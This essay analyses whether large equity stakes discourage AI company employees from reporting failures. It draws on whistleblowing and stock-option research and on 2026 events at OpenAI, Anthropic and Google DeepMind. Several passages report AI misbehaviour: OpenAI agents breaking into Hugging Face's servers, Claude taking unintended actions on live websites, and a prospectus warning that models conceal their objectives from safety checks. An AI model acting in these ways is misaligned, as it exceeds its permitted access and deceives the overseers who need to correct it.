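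Even when the right to compensation is clear, its value depends on the employee's chance of winning. If the employee in the cost example had made a protected report and had a 40 per cent chance of recovering the full $3 million after a dismissal, the expected loss from dismissal would fall from $900,000 to $540,000. The bill would make winning easier by requiring the employee to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation when a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

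They also suggest speeding up the vesting of a whistleblower's shares as part of the remedy. An employee fired for making a protected report could then leave with the equity that the firing was supposed to take away.

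## Whether news of a failure lowers the value of staff shares

The cost example assumed that news of a failure would lower the value of the employee's shares by 3 per cent. Research on listed companies suggests this is reasonable for accusations of financial misconduct, but there is very little evidence about AI failures.

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, used an event study to examine American listed companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misdeeds. An event study compares a share's movement around an announcement with that of the whole market. If a company's shares fell 4 per cent over five days while the market fell 1.2 per cent, the market-adjusted fall would be 2.8 per cent. Call and Rajgopal later worked on the study that linked stock options to fewer whistleblowing allegations.

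The average fall in their sample was also 2.8 per cent over five days. Accusations that managers had manipulated reported profits, known as earnings management, led to a larger fall of 7.3 per cent. For an employee with $7 million of equity, these falls would come to $196,000 and $511,000.

After the first week, the accused companies were more likely than similar companies that had not been accused to correct their published accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and improve their governance. Their later profits and stock returns were also worse, so the five-day figure may understate what shareholders eventually lost. But the whistleblowers did not cause all of that loss, since a company with false accounts is likely to get into trouble whether or not an employee speaks.

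An accusation of false accounting implies that the profits investors used to value the company were wrong. A failed safety test does not change past profits, so it lowers the share price only if investors expect expensive consequences, such as lost customers or a delayed product. Many AI failures will probably cost shareholders less than 2.8 per cent, but a few could cost them far more.

### What event studies of AI incidents can tell

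*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent, adjusted for normal returns, at five American banks and financial firms that had AI incidents. But the wider financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days.

Five companies are too few for the average to mean much, since one loss of 80 per cent and four of 6.3 per cent would give the same average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them, so some of the loss may have come from other problems. These firms used AI, and shareholders of a company that develops it may react differently.

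The literature on cyberattacks is much larger, and many event studies find that a company's shares fall after an attack. However, the average effect can lose its statistical significance once researchers correct for biases in the usual calculations. The effect also depends on how severe the attack is and how credible the news is.

The effect of a failure is hard to measure partly because share prices move a lot for other reasons. Suppose a company's shares typically move 5 per cent a day on unrelated news. Over five days, those movements would add up to about 11 per cent, four times the average fall of 2.8 per cent that Bowen and colleagues found. Averaging across 100 such companies would reduce the noise to about 1.1 per cent, but nobody could detect a 2.8 per cent effect from one failure at one company. The steep fall in Anthropic's share price in its first days of trading would have hidden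 an effect of that size.

A larger sample of AI incidents already exists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, comparing each incident with the filing in force when it began and the next filing. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society. Companies seemed to add a missing harm to their next filing only where someone could hold them to account for it.

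The researchers did not examine share prices, but they propose that future work link the incidents to fines, lawsuits and stock returns. This could show whether companies left incidents out because they cost little, or failed to warn investors about a real financial risk. If most incidents cost little, staff who publicise harms to people outside the company would have little reason to fear that their shares would lose value.

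### How a private company gets its price

Event studies need a daily share price. OpenAI doesn't have one, and Anthropic has had one only since 19 November 2026. A private company's share price comes from occasional negotiations.

In a funding round, a company and its main investors agree on a price for new shares. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares gives the valuation that newspapers report. The new shares often carry rights that staff shares lack, such as a right to be repaid first if the company is sold at a low price, so a staff share may be worth less than the price of a new share. A tender offer produces a separate valuation (Fortune, 2025).

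The price staff receive for their shares can depend heavily on when it was negotiated. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had recently bought $1 billion of OpenAI employee shares at a valuation of $300 billion. Investors were by then discussing another purchase at $500 billion. Negotiations for the first deal had started earlier, and the staff who sold in it accepted a price 40 per cent below the one under discussion for the second. A fall of 2.8 per cent would be hard to notice beside a gap that large.

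Bad news that arrives between two negotiations can affect only the next price, which also reflects everything else that has happened since the last one. Suppose a company's value grows by 5 per cent a month for six months, and a failure during that time reduces it by 3 per cent. The price at the next sale is then 30 per cent higher than before, instead of 34 per cent. Staff have less than they would have had without the failure, but they see only that their shares have gone up.

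The failure may not affect the price at all. Once both sides have agreed terms, reopening them can delay or end the deal, and a modest failure may not seem worth the trouble. OpenAI's staff share sale at an $86 billion valuation is a possible example. The company planned it for 2023 but completed it only in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The board fired Altman in the meantime, yet the sale went through at the valuation the press had reported in October 2023. Altman returned within days, so the investors may also have concluded that the crisis had done no lasting damage.

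When the share price is fixed, sellers who change their minds respond by offering more or fewer shares. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, notes that Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 came in below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some employees expected a better price after a listing. Staff who had heard bad news might instead rush to sell at the old price.

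### Two prices that followed bad news in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed an embarrassing failure in 2026 and then sold or bought shares at a price that showed no obvious damage.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before the disclosure | $852 billion, in March | $965 billion, in May |
| Disclosure | July: its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers | 9 October: Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
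| Next valuation | $852 billion, in August | About $1.5 trillion, in November |
| Who bought | OpenAI | Investors in the public offering and seven technology companies |

The price of OpenAI's August share purchase was probably settled before the public knew about Hugging Face, so the purchase is weak evidence that failures like these cost shareholders nothing. 金融界's article reports that OpenAI had been preparing the purchase since it completed its funding round in March. In *IPO前再套现*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that cites CNBC, 李 also dates the planning to before the disclosure. Altman had reportedly told staff in June that a sale would come very soon at the current share price.

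The August price is also a poor test because of who bought the shares. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought them in earlier staff sales, but this time OpenAI bought them itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. An outside investor who thought the break-in had damaged the company could have offered less or walked away. But OpenAI had reasons to keep the price up, because a cut would have annoyed the staff it wanted to retain and might have made the company look weak to investors while it was considering a listing.

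An unchanged price can also hide a loss if the company is growing fast. If OpenAI's business had gained 10 per cent in value since March, a valuation of $852 billion in August would be about 9 per cent too low. The break-in might explain some or none of that gap. There were other reasons for caution, as CTech notes that technology stocks had been volatile enough by June for OpenAI to consider delaying its listing.

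Anthropic's price came from outside investors, which makes it more informative. The company proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November and sold at $83. It also raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Demand held up well enough for the banks to exercise their option on another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26 billion of stock at the same price.

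But investors had known about Claude's unintended actions for a month when Anthropic proposed the price range. If the October report had made them less willing to pay, the range should already have reflected it. The sale at $83 shows that demand was stronger than the company and its banks had expected on 10 November, but not what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had had nothing to report.

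If the report lowered the price by 3 per cent, to $83, then without it the shares would have sold for about $85.57, and the average employee's stake would have been worth roughly $1.4 million more. The offering would still have looked like a great success at $83, and no employee could have told from the price that the report had reduced the value of their shares.

Anthropic's valuation at listing was a quarter below the figure of about $2 trillion that it had reportedly been aiming for several months before, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). Blaming the report for this shortfall would be the opposite mistake, because investors had become more nervous about AI stocks in general, and some thought Anthropic expensive even at the lower figure. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald,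 called the valuation "too rich for our tastes".

A loss of a few per cent from news of a failure would be even harder to detect at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55 per cent between May and November, although some of the increase was new money from investors.

Both companies also announced the failures themselves, so they could choose their words. Anthropic called the impact of Claude's actions minimal and said it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, so investors learned of the problem and the response together. When an employee leaks a test result to a reporter, the company doesn't get the chance to prepare an announcement like this.

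Some investors may have taken the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of strength. A model that can carry out a break-in is dangerous, but it is also very capable, and customers pay for capability. Investors would have no such reason to welcome a leaked report that a model regularly gives hospitals wrong answers.

### Reputation in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that damage to its reputation could hurt its business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's prospectus concern risks, and highlights Dario Amodei's reputation as one of them.

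The clearest account of how reputation affects sales concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome of the resulting court cases. It says customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

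Bad publicity could plausibly reduce profits in these ways, and therefore the value of staff shares. But the harm in this case would come from a refusal that many employees presumably supported and that may have made Anthropic more attractive to other customers. An employee could not easily predict which effect would be larger.

The prospectus also warns that misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. The company adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives from some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The world's available insurance might not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

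These warnings give a shareholder little help in estimating the cost of a particular failure. A company that lists a risk gains some protection if shareholders later sue over it, so its lawyers have reason to include remote dangers as well as likely ones. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic sees a link between its reputation and its revenue, but they reveal little about how strong that link is.

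### Whether candour can raise the value

Anthropic presents itself as taking safety seriously, and some customers may choose it for that reason. If so, reporting its own failures could help sales. A bank that buys an AI model wants to hear about a flaw before a criminal finds it, and may prefer a supplier with a record of admitting mistakes.

Investors might also value a habit of reporting failures, but trust alone does not raise a company's average value. Suppose a hidden failure reduces a company's value from $100 billion to $80 billion, and investors think half of all companies have one. They will pay $90 billion for a company that never reports anything. If they trust a company to report every failure, they will pay $100 billion when it reports none and $80 billion when it reports one. If it has a failure half the time, its average value is still $90 billion.

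Candour raises the company's average value only if it changes how the company works or what customers will pay. If staff who can speak freely catch problems early enough to cut the chance of a serious failure to 30 per cent, that average rises to $94 billion. Bowen and colleagues found that accused companies often improved their governance afterwards, which suggests that disclosure can lead companies to fix problems. But those companies' shares continued to do badly, so if the fixes helped the share price, they did not do so quickly.

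Anthropic's listing is only weak evidence that investors reward candour. They bought more shares than the company had first planned to sell, at a higher price, three weeks after it published a warning that advanced AI might destroy humanity. But that warning described a danger all the leading developers share, and investors may be less forgiving if Anthropic discloses a defect in Claude that its competitors have avoided.

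Any benefit from candour also depends on the company disclosing the failure itself. In the example, if an employee reveals a failure at a company that investors never trusted, the company's value falls from $90 billion to $80 billion, or 11 per cent. If an employee reveals the same failure at a trusted company that hid it, the company's value falls from $100 billion to $80 billion, or 20 per cent, and could fall further as investors wonder what else it has hidden. Staff at a company with a reputation for honesty may therefore lose more money when a colleague exposes a cover-up. They also have a stronger financial reason to press their managers to report the failure first.

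## Whether employees who hold stock report less wrongdoing

The cost example assumed that employees consider their shares when deciding whether to speak up. Researchers have mostly tested this by studying accounting fraud at ordinary companies, where lawsuits and published accounts leave records to compare.

### Option grants at companies accused of misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal used a Stanford database of class actions, which are lawsuits brought on behalf of many shareholders, to find 784 cases from 1996 to 2011 that accused 663 companies of misreporting their finances. The alleged violations covered 1,243 company-years, according to AthensCEO. The researchers compared these companies with every company that faced no such allegation in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay at American companies.

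The study measured the options each company granted to rank-and-file staff as a percentage of all its shares. Companies do not publish every employee's grants, so studies of this kind usually take the company's total and subtract what the top executives received. The remainder covers everyone from receptionists to managers just below the top, so it cannot show whether the few people who knew about the misreporting held any options.

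The researchers chose to study options partly because false accounts usually raise the share price, so an employee's gain depends on the falsehood lasting. Posner reports the average grants.

| Companies | Period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Accused of misreporting | Before it began | 2.17% |
| Accused of misreporting | While it continued | 2.49% |
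| Accused of misreporting | After it came out | 1.67% |
| Not accused | Whole study | 1.62% |
| Accused, with a whistleblower | While it continued | 1.37% |
| Accused, without a whistleblower | While it continued | 2.44% |

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, reports that companies accused of misreporting granted 14 per cent more options while misreporting, followed by a 32 per cent drop. Morris describes the 14 per cent as the gap between accused companies and the rest, but it matches the rise from the accused companies' own earlier level, from 2.17 to 2.49. The gap between them and the comparison group was 54 per cent.

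Most of that gap existed before the misreporting began, when the accused companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the comparison group. The gap then widened to 0.87 points. If managers granted extra options to buy silence, those options account for only a little over a third of the final gap.

Accused companies without whistleblowers granted 78 per cent more options during the misreporting than those with them. Their staff also held more options in total, equal to 6.14 per cent of the company's shares, compared with 3.47 per cent. Average grants in both groups were below the 2.49 per cent average for all accused companies. That is impossible if all three averages come from the same observations, so the researchers presumably used a slightly different sample for this comparison.

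The 78 per cent is a difference in option grants, so it does not mean that options made staff 78 per cent less likely to speak. Morris notes that only about a tenth of the companies had a whistleblower, so the comparison depends on roughly 66 companies. The sample also leaves out companies that nobody caught. If options keep some frauds hidden by discouraging staff from speaking, the study understates the effect of options.

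The extra options were probably worth little to each person. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 2,000 ordinary employees and raises its option grants to them from 2.17 to 2.49 per cent of its shares. Each employee would get options on another $1,600 of stock on average, and would gain $320 if the share price rose by a fifth. Few people would hide a fraud for that amount, though managers could have given most of the extra options to the accountants in a position to report it.

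### Sloan's reply

In a reply that the journal printed directly after the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He wanted further research to rule out other explanations and establish employees' motives.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, set out two of Sloan's alternative explanations. One is that a company running out of cash has a reason both to make its accounts look better and to pay staff in options, which require no cash. *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees*, a study of 756 companies from 1994 to 1997, supports the part about options. It found that companies used more option pay when they needed capital and had trouble raising it.

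The other alternative explanation is that the shares were overpriced. If managers have inflated the share price with false accounts, options on those shares are a cheap way to pay employees who think the price is accurate. Grants would then rise during the misreporting and fall once it came out, even if no manager had thought about whistleblowers.

A permanent difference between honest and dishonest companies cannot explain the rise and fall in grants, because both happened within the accused companies. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 78 per cent gap was statistically significant. But a cash shortage or an inflated share price can begin and end with the misreporting, and would produce the same timing as an attempt to buy silence.

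Sloan's alternative explanations account for the 78 per cent gap less easily, because every company in that comparison was accused of misreporting. Other differences between the companies might explain it. For example, a young technology company tends to grant employees a larger fraction of its shares than an old manufacturer does, and it may have far fewer employees who could report wrongdoing. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they can measure them.

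The study gives fairly good evidence that option grants rose during misreporting, weaker evidence that the options kept anyone quiet, and the weakest evidence that managers intended that effect.

### Restricted stock and rewards

In an experiment, researchers choose what kind of pay each participant imagines or receives, so they can separate the effect of pay from other differences between companies. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared restricted stock, which the holder cannot yet sell, with unrestricted stock. They also varied whether a whistleblower could expect a large financial reward.

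When large rewards were available, restricted stock could make managers more likely to blow the whistle than unrestricted stock did. This is the best experimental support for the idea that owners who cannot sell their stock have more reason to report wrongdoing. Without large rewards, however, restricted stock could make a whistleblowing system less effective.

Rose and colleagues point out that a manager with unrestricted stock can sell before the bad news comes out. If a manager instead holds $1 million of restricted stock, and an accusation would lower the price by 7.3 per cent, the average fall when whistleblowers allege earnings management, reporting costs the manager $73,000. That is a reason to keep quiet, but a reward of $500,000 would more than cover the loss. The manager would also have a reason to act early, since a bigger collapse later would reduce the value of stock they still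 could not sell.

*Managerial Incentives and Corporate Fraud* (Johnson, 2009) summarises research on actual executives. The researchers also considered unrestricted stock the greater danger, concluding that it can tempt executives into fraud because the holder bears the full loss when the share price falls. That finding is about committing fraud, and an executive who avoids fraud may still fail to report someone else's.

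### Four versions of one option grant

Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested the effect of options in more detail in a working paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. All 211 participants had received stock options from a current or former employer. About 55 per cent were controllers or managers and 32 per cent were executives.

Each participant read about a department manager who discovers that a superior, the division manager, is repeatedly recording ordinary expenses as assets, which overstates profits. Options make up about 80 per cent of the department manager's yearly pay. In one version, the first 25 per cent of the options vest the next day, and in another, they vest in four years. The share price is $30 in every version, and the exercise price is either $20, which makes the options valuable, or $40, which makes them worthless for now.

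Participants then rated how likely they were to report the superior through an anonymous website, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

| First options vest | Exercise price $20 | Exercise price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The $20 column is the relevant one for AI companies, where long-serving staff hold options worth many times their exercise price. There, people who had to wait four years for their options to vest were less willing to report than people whose options vested the next day. Rose and colleagues found the opposite for restricted stock when rewards were large, whereas Scheetz and colleagues offered no reward.

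The differences are small and uncertain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the direction they predicted. In the usual two-sided test, a pattern this strong would appear about 7 per cent of the time if vesting and price had no combined effect. The pattern became clearer after they adjusted for experience, self-interest and the tendency to give flattering answers.

They also advise companies to grant options that vest far in the future and have no immediate value. That advice is hard to justify from these results, because the average for such options (5.80) was not significantly higher than the two lowest averages.

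Holding options made no clear difference by itself. A control group of 216 employees averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scheetz and colleagues see this as support for Sloan. But the comparison is a weak test, because 57 per cent of the control group had held options at some time, and the group was younger and had a higher proportion of men than the option holders.

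The researchers asked participants whose options vested the next day whether they would sell after discovering the false accounts. About 65 per cent said they would, and 85 per cent said they realised this was insider trading. Those who planned to sell were as willing to report as those who did not. Some of the group's high score may therefore come from people who expected to protect their own money first.

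Most of the option holders rated their willingness to report above the midpoint of the scale, with an average of 5.69 out of 7, but only about a tenth of the companies in Call and colleagues' study had a whistleblower. Choosing a number on a survey is much easier than accusing a boss. The anonymous website also removed much of the risk of dismissal, which was the largest loss in the cost example unless the company could cancel vested equity. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people worry about the share price, and it may not capture the fear of losing unvested equity at all.

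*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) reports that as the vesting date of restricted stock moved further away, whistleblowing tended to increase among people at public companies but decrease among people at private ones. One possible reason is that staff at a private company may be unable to sell their stock even after it vests, so a distant vesting date does less to delay a sale and more to keep them dependent on the employer.

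### What equity does before there is anything to report

Staff who own equity may also help create the problem. Holderness and colleagues studied 9,508 company-years of data from 2004 to 2016, looking for earnings management both in the accounts and in business decisions that make performance look better than it is. Companies whose ordinary staff held more options did more of it.

The link came from business decisions, not accounting estimates. For example, staff gave customers overly generous credit, which brings in sales now but bad debts later. Or they produced too many goods, which spreads factory costs over more units and makes each one look cheaper to make. Ordinary employees have more opportunity to do these things than to change the accounts.

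Holderness and colleagues tested Sloan's two alternative explanations, cash shortages and overpricing, on their own data. Cash shortages had some influence on new option grants, and there was very little evidence for overpricing, but neither explained the link with earnings management. This makes Sloan's alternatives somewhat less convincing in general, but it does not settle what happened in Call and colleagues' sample, because Holderness and colleagues measured earnings management, not whistleblowing. They also could not tell whether ordinary staff had started the manipulation or executives had ordered it.

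The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more effect on the result, and weaker at companies whose boards were more independent. An independent board may therefore limit the harm without taking away employees' stock options.

Birkhead's *Keeping them honest?* found less manipulation of accounting estimates at companies with broad employee ownership, which seems to contradict this. But Birkhead studied shares that employees often cannot sell until they leave or retire, while Holderness and colleagues studied options. An employee who must hold shares for twenty years gains little from misleading results in a single quarter.

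Accountants provide a more direct test because they see the false entries. *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024) uses pay records for individual accounting staff. Companies that paid their accountants relatively well tended to publish better accounts, especially where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

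The form of pay may matter too. *How Accounting Employees’ Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the researchers' earlier summary of their study, covers 384 listed American companies between 2000 and 2004. It reports "some evidence" that financial reporting was worse where more of the accountants' pay came from bonuses and equity. The abstract of the published study mentions only the finding about the level of pay, so the finding about equity deserves less weight.

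Armstrong doubts that junior accountants start frauds. In *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023), he said it was easier to believe "they could turn a blind eye to it". A good fixed salary gives them something to lose if the fraud comes out, but no share of the gains while it lasts.

### From false accounts to failed safety tests

These studies are about accounting. News of a failed safety test may lower the share price less than news of false accounts, so employees who own shares may have less reason to hide a failed test.

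A safety failure is also harder to recognise than a broken accounting rule, which gives employees who hold stock more room to convince themselves that nothing is wrong. The experiments could not measure this effect because participants were told that something was wrong.

Almost none of the employees in Call and colleagues' sample could have expected a large payment for reporting, because the SEC's current reward programme, as Posner notes, took effect only in August 2011. An AI company employee who reports a dangerous but legal product cannot expect one either. In Rose and colleagues' experiment, restricted stock discouraged whistleblowing most when large rewards were missing.

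OpenAI is also private, and Scheetz found that distant vesting dates were associated with less reporting at private companies. Both findings suggest that restrictions on selling would discourage OpenAI's staff from reporting. Scheetz found the opposite at public companies, and that finding has been more relevant to Anthropic's staff since the company listed.

Employee stakes at Anthropic are far larger than those researchers have studied. Birkhead cites an average holding of about $27,000 for ordinary employees and $2.2 million for managers, and argues that small stakes give staff little reason to manipulate profits. The average Anthropic employee had about $44 million at the listing, twenty times the managers' average. Staff together held options and stock units worth about 15 per cent of the company, compared with 6.14 per cent at the accused companies that had no whistleblowers.

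The effect cannot simply be scaled up, because wealth can also make people independent. AI companies' staff may also be better at noticing problems. *Curbing Corporate Fraud From Within* (2026) found less fraud at companies with better-educated ordinary employees, and attributed this to closer monitoring and less pressure over earnings. The study used education as its measure of employee quality, so it cannot show whether educated staff would monitor as closely if they had a fortune at stake.

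Holderness and colleagues' finding may apply to AI companies better than the research on whistleblowing does. Staff at an AI company have much more control over how it builds and tests its models than over its accounts. An engineer who shortens a safety evaluation so that a model can launch before a share sale resembles a salesperson who offers reckless credit at the end of a quarter. Nobody has tested this comparison, but it suggests that equity could affect safety even if employees reported every failure they saw.

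Financial rewards are the only remedy with direct experimental support. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment about law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. Such law-breaking resembles a safety failure more than accounting fraud does. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. The prospect of public approval or disapproval could raise or lower reporting, depending on how aware the public was of the harm.

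A legislature extending rewards to AI safety would still have to decide how large to make them. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker who could either fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when the reward is moderate, but when it is too large, the manager expects the worker to report the defect and says less, so serious problems can go unfixed. A reward big enough to outweigh $44 million of stock could easily have that effect.

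## What AI company staff with large stakes have done

The only direct evidence about staff with stakes as large as those at AI companies comes from a handful of public cases, and outsiders rarely know exactly what the employee involved owned.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Altman returned that week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

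For most employees, the best financial result was for the board to give in. They were waiting for the tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value earlier that year, and the investors might have withdrawn or cut the price if Altman had not returned. Carrying out the threat to leave could also have cost staff money, because they would have lost their unvested units and kept vested units in a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but it was unclear how it would have valued the units.

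The letter gave other reasons. It complained that the board had never produced written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and that directors had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that some staff were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer. She said others loved their team, cared about the work or feared for their jobs, and that people were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner was not neutral, but her account is believable partly because she did not attribute staff support for Altman entirely to greed.

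Money explains why staff wanted Altman back better than it explains why each of them signed the letter. Suppose an employee had $3 million in units, and losing Altman permanently would have halved their value. If the letter as a whole raised the chance of his return by 60 percentage points, it was worth $900,000 to that employee. But one signature among 700 contributed only about $1,300 of that, so an employee who cared only about money had little reason to sign rather than rely on colleagues to do it. Once most colleagues had signed, though, signing carried little risk and refusing stood out.

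Stakes also varied enormously in size, from those of founders to those of recruits with nothing vested, yet more than nine in ten people did the same thing. Either the stake made little difference to individual decisions or other pressures overwhelmed it. So few people refused that nobody could tell which explanation is right, even with a full list of who owned what.

Most of the staff who revolted did not know what the directors had against Altman, so they were not hiding a failure. But in their letter they demanded his return without first asking for an investigation. A law firm later reviewed the matter, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that required his removal.

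Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, later testified that before the revolt he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. As a co-founder, he presumably had one of the larger stakes, but he still went to the board. When the company seemed about to collapse, he signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He may have changed his mind because of the money, or because he didn't want to destroy something he had helped to build.

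### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and lost all his equity there. He told Axios that he had worked at the company for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any stock vested. He lost the equity under the ordinary vesting schedule, but he chose when to leave and would have kept part of it by staying two more months. Axios mentions no exit agreement, and Anthropic did not need one to keep unvested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo's case was different because he believed that refusing to sign OpenAI's papers meant giving up units that had already vested.

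The size of Coxon's grant is not public. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, the first $500,000 would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He would have had to work there for another three and a half years to earn the other $3.5 million. It is accurate to say that he gave up his equity, but much of it was pay for work he had not yet done.

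He also kept his OpenAI equity. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent a total of three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he must have been at OpenAI for more than two and a half years. On the usual schedule, about two-thirds of his first OpenAI grant would have vested.

In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused the two companies of rushing to build superintelligent AI that can improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". In his view, AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and some of the people building them thought the systems could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He was warning about a general danger, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he was worried that it would start to, because companies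 under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Coxon became slightly more specific on 5 October, when he testified in person before all 51 members of the New York City Council. According to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026), he said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An investor or regulator could investigate that claim, but he did not tie it to a particular product or incident. Most of his testimony concerned the industry's "startup mindset" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026) and the risk of human extinction.

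Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, gave the council a more detailed complaint. He said he had sent the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Turner had first described this in an essay in July. He and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, while Coxon volunteered.

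The council was also considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon would probably have received nothing for his testimony under such a law, because he did not describe a violation.

The reaction inside Anthropic is more relevant to large stakes than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, backed Coxon's warning and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) describes the missing plan as one for controlling systems smarter than the people who build them.

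Hubinger had joined long before most of his colleagues, so his stake was probably large. He could still lose his job, and a stock market listing was about two months away. Yet he publicly admitted a gap in his company's preparations. His admission is better evidence than Coxon's resignation that employees with large stakes can be willing to speak publicly about problems. But he may have expected his managers to tolerate a general remark more readily than a leaked test result.

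Coxon kept campaigning. According to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, he told an audience at Stanford in November that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. Despite the publicity, he also said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". If he is right about why companies talk of slowing down, employees have influence because they can leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Unvested equity weakens that influence by making it expensive to leave. Nolan reports that Coxon also spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

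### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

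OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not publish the details. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

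The three described what had happened in a four-page letter and in separate posts.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR, given orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |
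| Balesni | No specific reason reported | He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety first |

These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have given METR information that OpenAI's rules required him to withhold. Wang did not deny having the access, but that does not establish whether she misused it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might have good reason to protect. She also quotes lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

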